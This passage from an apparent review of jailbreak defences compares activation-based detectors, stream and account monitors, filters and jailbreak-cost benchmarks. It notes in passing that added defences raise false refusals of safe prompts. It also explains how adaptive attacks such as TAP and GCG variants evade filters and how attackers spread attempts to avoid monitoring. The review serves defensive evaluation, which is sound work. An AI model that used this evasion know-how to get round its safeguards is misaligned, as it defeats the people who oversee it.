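This is called the Mahalanobis distance, and it gives heavy weight to even a small departure in a number that normally varies little. RTV calculates the distance to both clusters and keeps the smaller one. Suppose, for example, that the fingerprint is a single number, which averages 0.2 for harmless prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and −0.4 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A prompt at 0 is four standard deviations from both averages, so RTV flags it.

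RTV lets an openly harmful request through because it is close to one of the two clusters, but the model will usually refuse it anyway. RTV flags prompts that fit neither cluster, and the jailbreaks that Derya and Sunar studied tended to fit neither.

They tested RTV on Llama-3-8B with 50 prompts for each of nine standard attacks, at a false positive rate of about 5%. It caught every prompt from five of the attacks. These are some of the results, with JBShield's for comparison:

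| Attack | RTV caught | JBShield caught |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in Zulu | 100% | 99% |
| Requests in the Base64 encoding | 100% | 97% |
| GCG | 88% | 98% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 97% |
| PAIR | 58% | 77% |

RTV does best on attacks that look least like ordinary English. In PAIR, a language model writes a jailbreak in natural prose and refines it until it works, and the fingerprints of these prompts lie close to those of harmless ones. The 58% result for PAIR comes from only 50 prompts, so it is uncertain by about 14 points in either direction, but it is clearly lower than the results for Zulu and Base64.

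Derya and Sunar call this a fundamental challenge for any detector that works from activations. That seems too strong, because MTK scored 0.94 on PAIR with a version of Llama 3 of the same size. The two papers use different measures and prompts, so the scores don't show which detector is better. However, 15 numbers from three layers may leave out information that the other layers contain.

### Separating the goal from the framing

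FrameShield, introduced in *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, February 2026), is designed for readable attacks like PAIR. The paper divides a prompt into a goal (what the user wants) and a framing (how they present it). In a jailbreak, these correspond roughly to the payload and the exploit. The idea comes from psychology. Psychologists have found that people judge a treatment differently when it is described as having "90% survival" rather than "10% mortality".

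A prompt's goal and its framing are mixed together in a model's activations, so the researchers trained a small neural network to separate them. GPT-4.1 wrote variations of existing prompts that either kept the goal and changed the framing, or kept the framing and changed the goal, which brought the collection to 6,269 prompts. The network converts a prompt's activations into two lists of numbers. It was trained to make the first list similar for prompts with the same goal and the second similar for prompts with the same framing, while keeping enough information in the two lists together to reconstruct the original activations.

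FrameShield uses only the second list. From about 1,200 harmless prompts, it learns the main ways in which ordinary framings vary. For a new prompt, it removes whatever this variation explains and measures the remainder. It flags the prompt if the remainder is larger than for 95% of the harmless prompts.

Framing and goal were only partly separated. In Llama-3-8B, differences in framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing numbers, and differences in goal explained 18%. Farzam and colleagues intended some overlap, since not every goal makes sense in every framing, but this much overlap means the detector may be reacting partly to the goal.

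A version of FrameShield that picks the most informative layer classified between 74% and 94% of prompts correctly, across eight models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. JBShield classified between 59% and 75% correctly on the same data. The researchers say that FrameShield can generalise to goals it has not seen, which follows from the design if the separation works. They don't show that it generalises to new framings, which matters more for detecting new jailbreaks. They started with jailbreaks from the research that introduced PAIR, and GPT-4.1 wrote new framings in a similar style. The final detector learns only from harmless prompts, but the network that produces its input numbers had already been trained on jailbreaks.

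A detector that ignores the goal also can't distinguish an elaborate fictional framing around a forbidden request from the same framing around a chapter of a thriller. It would flag a novelist's prompt unless the framing was common enough to count as ordinary.

### A stream of attacks unlike any known one

Each of these detectors evaluates one prompt at a time. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, from October 2026, introduces Persist-3, which examines a stream of prompts. Persist-3 assumes the prompts are attacks and tests whether any attack method the developer already knows could have produced them. If none could, it sends the rest of the stream for stricter review.

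For each known source $k$, meaning one attack method used against one model, the developer sets aside $n_k$ example prompts. Persist-3 measures how far the activations of each example lie from those typical of the source, which gives the distances $R_{k,i}$. It measures the new prompt $x$ in the same way, which gives $S_k(x)$, and calculates

$$p_k(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : R_{k,i} \ge S_k(x)\}}{n_k + 1},$$

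where # counts the examples at least as far out as the new prompt. This is a conformal p-value. If $x$ really does come from source $k$, the chance that $p_k(x)$ is 0.05 or less is at most 5%, whatever the distribution of the distances.

A small p-value can occur by chance, so Persist-3 converts each one into $-\ln p_k$, which is large when the p-value is small, and averages over the last ten prompts. It then takes the lowest average among the known sources:

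$$C_{k,t} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=t-9}^{t} -\ln p_k(x_r), \qquad C_t = \min_k C_{k,t}.$$

The minimum matters because prompts from one known source usually fit every other source badly. Persist-3 should raise an alarm only if even the best-fitting source fits badly. It raises one when $C_t$ reaches a threshold at three steps in a row.

Suppose, for example, that a developer knows two sources, a role-play attack and a cipher attack, and has 99 examples of each. Of these, 4 role-play examples and 19 cipher examples are at least as far out as a new prompt. The p-values are $5/100 = 0.05$ and $20/100 = 0.2$, which convert to 3.0 and 1.6. After averaging with the nine prompts before it, and continuing for three more prompts, the results might be:

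| Prompt | Average for role-play | Average for cipher | Lower of the two | At least 2.39? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | No |
| 21 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 22 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 | Yes |
| 23 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | Yes, so alarm |

If one of the known sources had produced the prompts, the average would be about 1. The researchers chose the threshold of 2.39 without data from the hidden attacks.

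Persist-3 was tested by withholding one of eleven attack methods at a time and switching to it halfway through a stream of 1,000 prompts. Persist-3 raised an alarm after the switch in 45.8% of the streams. A cumulative method, which adds up evidence over the whole stream, raised one in 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source. The cumulative method detects weak evidence that persists for a long time, whereas Persist-3 bases each decision on only the last 12 prompts.

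The more a new attack resembled a known one, the harder it was to identify as new, with a correlation of 0.98 between dissimilarity and detection across the eleven methods. The paper also proves an exact form of the general weakness of anomaly detection: if a new attack produces the same pattern of p-values as a known one, no rule based on those values can distinguish the two, however long the stream.

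The researchers then added both methods to existing guards and replayed stored attacks on Llama 2. The figures are shares of the attacks that had originally succeeded:

| Guard | Alone | With Persist-3 | With the cumulative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

The gain of 7 to 10 percentage points is less impressive than it looks. After an alarm, the system treats every later prompt in the stream as intercepted, so the share intercepted can only rise. For every 100 extra prompts sent for review, the system caught between 5.3 and 7.7 attacks that had got past the guard. Successful attacks made up 1,729 of the 29,200 prompts in these streams, or 5.9 in every 100, so reviewing extra prompts at random might have done about as well. The paper acknowledges that it lacks a comparison with another kind of alarm at the same alarm rate.

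MTK's 39.7% is also far below the results its designers reported. The replay used a different mix of attacks and counted only those that had worked, which may be harder to detect. Even so, the gap suggests that a detector's score can depend heavily on who assembles the test.

The streams contained no harmless prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how often Persist-3 would flag an ordinary customer. An operator could treat ordinary traffic as one more known source, but that traffic is so varied that a well-written attack might fit it too.

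### Watching an account over time

On a real service, the natural stream to monitor is everything one account sends. This is especially useful against new attacks because, even if a successful jailbreak looks ordinary, the attacker has often tried dozens of versions that failed, and the account's history contains all of them. Jain and colleagues suggested in 2023 that perplexity could help identify malicious users. An account that sends fifty lines of gibberish in an hour would be worth investigating, though a single line means very little.

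Attackers can avoid leaving such a history. They can practise on a model they run themselves, since attacks developed on open models often work on commercial ones. They can also spread their attempts over many accounts. A single business account may carry prompts from thousands of people, so one attacker barely changes the average.

A cumulative monitor is also more likely to raise a false alarm the longer an account is used, and accounts can last for years. In one experiment, *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* kept the thresholds fixed and lengthened streams of prompts from known sources. As the streams grew from 40 prompts to 1,000, the false alarm rate rose from 0 to 14.8% for the cumulative method and from 0.05% to 1.0% for Persist-3. Operators need a long history to catch slow attacks, but that history also gives the monitor more chances to flag a legitimate long-term customer.

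Monitoring accounts also reduces customers' privacy. Persist-3 itself stores only the last ten values for each known source. With eight sources, that is 80 numbers, far too few to reconstruct a message. But an alarm is useful only if a person or another model reads the conversation, and a customer who wants to contest a suspension needs the operator to have kept the text. So in practice, monitoring means storing conversations, as Anthropic does for 30 days with Fable 5. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and these records can leak, or a court can demand them.

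Anomaly detectors also burden some users more than others, because they flag unusual prompts, and a toxicologist, a crime writer or someone who writes in a rare language will send unusual prompts every day. A filter on single prompts inconveniences these users one message at a time, but an account monitor can count those messages together as grounds for restricting the account. Persist-3 has an advantage here because it discards an old source after 12 new prompts. An operator would still have to decide when to lift the stricter review, which in the paper stays on once an alarm has started it.

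### New to the detector, but not to its designers

GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR date from 2023. The researchers who built MTK, RTV and Persist-3 kept these attacks out of some or all of the training data, but they knew about the attacks when they designed the detectors and could tell from the results which designs worked. The paper on MTK compares several sizes of reference bank and several anomaly detectors on three of the ten test attacks, and MTK uses the settings that scored best. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* describes its main experiment as exploratory because the researchers planned it after seeing earlier results for the withheld attacks. When they divided the data differently in a shorter version of the test, detection fell from 0.467 to 0.414.

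In a stricter test, researchers would freeze the detector and then wait for someone to invent a new attack. Piet and colleagues came closer to this when they tested on ten months of jailbreaks, but they had trained their detector on attacks.

The models tested are also old or small. MTK's main text results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the results for RTV from Llama-3-8B alone, and the replay with Persist-3 from a version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The largest model in the FrameShield tests had 13 billion parameters. Anthropic's activation probes work on a much larger model, but they were trained on labelled examples of harmful exchanges. None of these experiments shows whether new jailbreaks also stand out as anomalies in a large model. Only companies with access to the internals of the leading models can test this on them.

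Most of the tests used automated versions of published attacks. The designers of MTK and RTV also attacked their own detectors with versions of GCG modified to evade them. The best of these attacks jailbroke the model and escaped detection 19% of the time against MTK and 7% against RTV. Those rates are low for an attacker who knows how the detector works, but they come from variants of a single search program that produces machine-optimised text. RTV was already much better at catching that kind of text than the fluent prose of PAIR, and its designers didn't adapt PAIR to evade it.

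## Measuring a detector: false alarms, repeated attempts and attackers who adapt

A detector can classify 99.9% of prompts correctly and still be wrong about most of the prompts it flags. This happens when attacks are rare, as they probably are on a popular chatbot.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose that a service receives 10 million prompts a day, and that 1 in 10,000 is an attack. Its detector misses 0.3% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. On an average day the results are:

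| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 997 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Harmless prompts | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |

The detector misses only three attacks, but it flags about 10,000 harmless prompts, so about 1 flag in 11 is an attack. If the developer halved the false positive rate to 0.05%, about 1 flag in 6 would be an attack. Halving the miss rate instead would catch one or two more attacks a day and barely change that proportion.

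Accuracy, the share of all prompts that a detector classifies correctly, is no help here. This detector makes 10,002 mistakes in 10 million prompts, so its accuracy is 99.9%. A program that let everything through would make only 1,000 mistakes, and its accuracy would be 99.99%.

Statisticians call the share of attacks among all inputs the base rate, and the share of flags that are correct the precision. With a base rate $b$, a miss rate $m$ and a false positive rate $f$,

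$$\text{precision} = \frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)f}.$$

If attacks are rare and the detector catches nearly all of them, $f$ must be about as small as $b$ for half the flags to be correct. In the example, the false positive rate would have to be 0.01%, a tenth of the actual rate.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through similar figures for a defence that stops 90% of attempts to deceive people and has a false positive rate of 1%. The defence's precision is 47.6% if 1 interaction in 100 is an attack, but 8.3% if 1 in 1,000 is. Since operators rarely know how common attacks are, the paper recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates. It also points out that the precision a defence needs depends on what happens after a flag. A phone call to confirm a large bank transfer is a small nuisance, so a bank can accept many false alarms there. For a chatbot,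 passing a request to a weaker model does less harm to an innocent user than suspending the account.

A cascade makes the low base rate of attacks less of a problem for its second stage. If the first stage forwards 5% of prompts, including nearly all the attacks, about 1 in 500 of the prompts that reach the second stage is an attack. But the harmless prompts that reach it are the ones that most resemble attacks, so the second stage will wrongly flag a larger share of them than it would of ordinary traffic.

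*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured the effect of such lookalikes in a related task, detecting AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of harmless runs that were hard to tell from attacks. When attacks made up 2% of runs, it raised about 12 false alarms for every correct one. If they made up 0.1%, only 0.4% of its alarms would be correct.

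### A good score at the wrong threshold

A false positive rate also depends on which harmless prompts researchers use to measure it. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that use a model's internals, including MTK, on four small language models. With each detector's threshold set to flag 5% of Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the language model.

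Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false positive rate back to about 5%, but it also let more attacks through. With Llama 2, MTK's average detection rate across twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0%.

Many researchers summarise a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A perfect detector scores 1.0, and random guessing scores 0.5. The AUROC covers every possible threshold, including those that no service would use.

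For example, a detector might give a group of attacks nearly the same score, with six of 100 harmless prompts scoring higher than the attacks and 94 scoring lower. Its AUROC would be 0.94. A developer who can tolerate only five false alarms would have to set the threshold above all the attacks and would catch none of them. Allowing a sixth false alarm would let the developer catch them all.

MTK came close to this on Llama 2 with SAA, an attack that adds machine-optimised text to a request. Its AUROC was 0.942, and it caught 11% of these attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%.

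A low AUROC can be misleading too. On Llama 2, a perplexity filter scored 0.57 on average, barely better than chance, while MTK scored 0.94. With thresholds set for 1% false positives, however, the perplexity filter caught 17% of attacks and MTK caught 12.5%. The filter is useless against most kinds of jailbreak, but it caught every SAA prompt. At that false positive rate, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 42% of attacks on average with any of the language models.

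MTK's results also depended on its reference bank. On Llama 3 it caught almost no SAA prompts until Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of its 800 malicious reference prompts with SAA-style prompts. It then caught all of them, but its average for the other eleven kinds of jailbreak fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. The bank that MTK's designers released gave unusually good results. In a comparison of 50 random versions, the released version had the highest average AUROC on three language models and the second highest on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues don't suggest a reason, but a new bank would probably give somewhat lower scores.

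### A hundred tries

A miss rate describes a single attempt, and an attacker can make many. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of getting past the detector, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $n$ attempts gets past is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

When $p$ is 1%, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and more than 99% after 500.

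Real attempts aren't independent. Many classifiers give the same text the same score every time, so resubmitting a blocked prompt achieves nothing, and a slightly altered version will often fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, a 1% miss rate could mean that the classifier always misses one attack in 100 and always blocks the other 99, however often someone repeats them.

Simply repeating a harmful request rarely works against leading models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) sent each of 360 harmful requests ten times to four models, without any jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave a usable answer at least once to 15 of the requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none.

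Attempts can also depend on one another in the attacker's favour. An attacker who learns from each failure, or tries very different approaches, may do better on the tenth attempt than on the first.

But failed attempts leave evidence. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt needs 100 attempts on average, and 99 of those produce a flag. If the operator suspends an account after its fifth flag, and the attempts are independent, the attacker's chance of getting a prompt through before suspension is $1-0.99^5$, or about 5%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an ordinary customer would collect five flags only after about 5,000 prompts, although a toxicologist might collect them in a morning.

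Repeated flags also reduce the base-rate problem. In the earlier example, a single flag has a 1 in 11 chance of indicating a real attack, but five flags from one account in an hour are much stronger evidence of one, unless the account belongs to someone like the toxicologist.

Attackers can spread their attempts across several companies' models as well as several accounts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement by the non-profit FAR.AI, describes a race between attackers who try one model after another and security staff who may notice the failed attempts. The staff are at a disadvantage because each company normally has records only of attempts on its own models.

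### Attacks written before the filter, and after it

Researchers often test a filter on stored attacks that weren't designed to evade it. Xin, Chen and colleagues applied ten published attack methods to seven language models and checked the prompts and responses with six filters (*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Findings of ACL 2026). Nearly every method was detected by at least one filter. An attack called TAP succeeded 98% of the time against the small model Mistral-7B, but when OpenAI's o3 acted as the filter, only 1% of attempts passed both the prompt check and the response check. They conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated these attacks by testing them on models without filters.

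This is good evidence that a filter helps, but "at least one filter" is a generous standard, because Prompt Guard blocked almost everything, including every harmless prompt in a separate test. Of the other filters, o3 was generally the most effective, and it flagged 14% of the harmless prompts. Llama Guard flagged 6%. The harmless prompts were on the same topics as the harmful ones, such as a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved, so ordinary traffic would cause fewer false alarms.

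The result for Prompt Guard is also hard to reconcile with the tests by Wang and colleagues, in which it let through nearly all the prompts that, like TAP's, were written and refined by another language model. The two teams may have interpreted Prompt Guard's output differently, because it has one label for jailbreaks and another for injected instructions. A team that counts both labels as a flag will catch more attacks but also block more innocent users.

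In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attackers had defeated twelve published defences. This doesn't contradict the ACL study because, as with Cohen's computer viruses, every known attack can have a filter that catches it even if no filter catches every attack. An operator has to choose a filter before the attack arrives, and the attacker can then choose an attack that evades it. Running all the filters at once would make evasion harder, but their false alarms would add up.

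Xin and colleagues found the same difference in a small experiment of their own. They put OpenAI's moderation filter around Mistral-7B and ran TAP, which rewrites a prompt repeatedly until it works. The standard version, which doesn't take the filter into account while searching, succeeded 28.4% of the time. A version that kept searching until the response also passed the filter succeeded 88.3% of the time, compared with 97.6% when there was no filter.

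They take this as support for their view that filters make attacks take more effort. But the average number of rounds rose only from 2.0 to 3.4, a difference of seconds or minutes for an automated attack.

### One defence, tested both ways

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, November 2026) measured how much the choice of test matters, using 300 harmful tasks and two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the fixed test, each model received one standard prompt per task. In the adaptive test, another language model wrote a prompt, read the reply and tried again, up to ten times.

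They compared three defences. A "self-reminder" adds a note about the model's safety obligations, and "spotlighting" marks the user's message as data and tells the model not to treat it as instructions. The layered defence combines the two and adds a detector. The same model rereads its response in a separate context, without the attacker's prompt, and the system replaces the response with a refusal if the model judges it harmful. These are the shares of tasks on which the attacks succeeded:

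| Defence | Qwen, fixed test | Qwen, up to ten tries | Llama, fixed test | Llama, up to ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered defence did best throughout, but on Qwen the attacker still succeeded on nearly half the tasks. The fixed test could also lead a developer to choose the wrong defence. On Llama, the self-reminder and spotlighting performed almost equally well in that test, but with ten tries the attacker beat spotlighting about twice as often as the self-reminder.

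If attempts were independent, the layered defence's single-attempt rates of 9.7% and 4.0% would rise to about 64% and 34% over ten attempts. The actual ten-attempt rates are lower, at 45.0% and 11.7%, probably because some tasks are much harder to get an answer to than others.

Most of the increase came from having more tries rather than from reading the replies. On a sample of 100 tasks with Qwen, the fixed test had produced 11 successes. On the same tasks, the attacker beat the layered defence on 41 when it learned only that each try had failed, and on 48 when it could read the replies. Less informative refusals would therefore do little to stop attackers, at least in this setting.

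Stored attacks are a poor substitute for a live attacker. When Bayoumi and colleagues took the prompts that had defeated a defended Qwen and tried each once on Llama with the same defence, only 7% worked. A developer who tested the Llama system with them would be reassured but would learn little about how well it resists someone attacking it directly.

The later stages of a cascade, however good, can't catch harmful prompts that the first stage doesn't send them. This happened in an abandoned early design, where a classifier screened each prompt and only suspicious ones got the extra protection. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful prompts as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

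In a test of safe prompts that sound dangerous, the layered defence raised false refusals from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Most of these came from the added instructions. The detector accounted for only 16 of the 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama.

An automatic grader scored which attacks had succeeded, and such graders can overcount successes. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 responses that a grader from the same benchmark had counted as harmful, only 3 contained help that someone could act on. The comparisons between defences should still hold, since the same grader scored them all, but 45% may overstate the danger. However, the attacker was a small model with only ten tries, and a more capable model or one with more tries would probably succeed more often. The eight adaptive runs took about 165 hours on one consumer graphics card, which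 most developers could afford.

### Hours of expert work

Since a determined attacker may eventually succeed against any detector, some testers measure how much effort success takes. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak that would produce help with biological misuse from one leading model, and over 7 hours for another model released six months later (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025). They also found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested up to December 2025.

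This is real progress, but part of the difference comes from what was already public. The experts broke the first model with a known attack but had to develop a new one for the second. If the new attack became public, the next person might need only minutes to break the second model.

The times also vary greatly between recent models and between kinds of request. For biological misuse, one provider's model took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and another's took over 5 hours. For one model, the experts needed over 5 hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests but only 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request. The institute attributes such differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. More capable models were only slightly harder to attack.

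In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this testing, Davies calls the time needed "a pretty rough metric". It depends on the attacker, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. The experts' methods also improve from year to year, so seven hours for the later model may represent a bigger improvement in its defences than the raw times suggest. The times don't show how many of the experts' prompts were blocked, which could matter more to a criminal than the hours spent. They don't measure risk directly either, because a model can comply with a request but give an answer that is wrong or that a novice can't use.

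### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard expresses effort in dollars. Timm and colleagues collected 67 simple jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and had a program combine them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The researchers tried each attack on a few harmful requests first and ran only the promising ones on the full set, which had 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. The results from July 2026 were:

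| Model | Found among 1,000 random attacks | Found among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The first two prices are what the researchers spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. The last two are statistical estimates. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 do, so an attacker should expect to test several hundred before finding one that works. The $14,200 is the cost of testing that many. It is a minimum because the true success rate may be lower, or even zero.

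The prices depend heavily on how they are calculated. FAR.AI's announcement gives $24 for a cybersecurity jailbreak of Grok 4.5. The paper also models an attacker who tests one combination at a time and stops at the first success, and it corrects for attacks that are nearly the same. The same jailbreak costs $206 by that method, or $954 if the attacker skips the quick preliminary test. The order of the models doesn't change, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any single price.

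The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are too low for someone starting from nothing. They are probably too high for a skilled attacker, since more than three-quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one domain. They also leave out the cost of getting caught or losing accounts.

FAR.AI's tests excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which helps explain how two models could withstand all 1,500 attacks when the UK institute had broken every system it tested. FAR.AI searched for low-effort attacks that anyone might put together, while the institute's experts could spend hours on one target. A company whose model fails FAR.AI's test has an obvious problem to fix, but a pass is little evidence that the model would resist an expert.

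Timm and colleagues checked that responses were detailed and relevant, but not that they were correct. They cite research suggesting that jailbreaks no longer make the most capable models less accurate, whereas Cunningham and colleagues had measured large losses in accuracy from two attacks on the older Claude Opus 4. The automatic graders missed about 24% of the successes that people identified in a sample, so the true number of successful jailbreaks is probably higher than reported.

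The ranking doesn't measure false alarms, so a model that refused to discuss chemistry at all would do very well in the chemical domain. FAR.AI also tested Claude Fable 5 before Anthropic loosened its biology classifiers, so the July result can't show whether the later version is equally hard to jailbreak.
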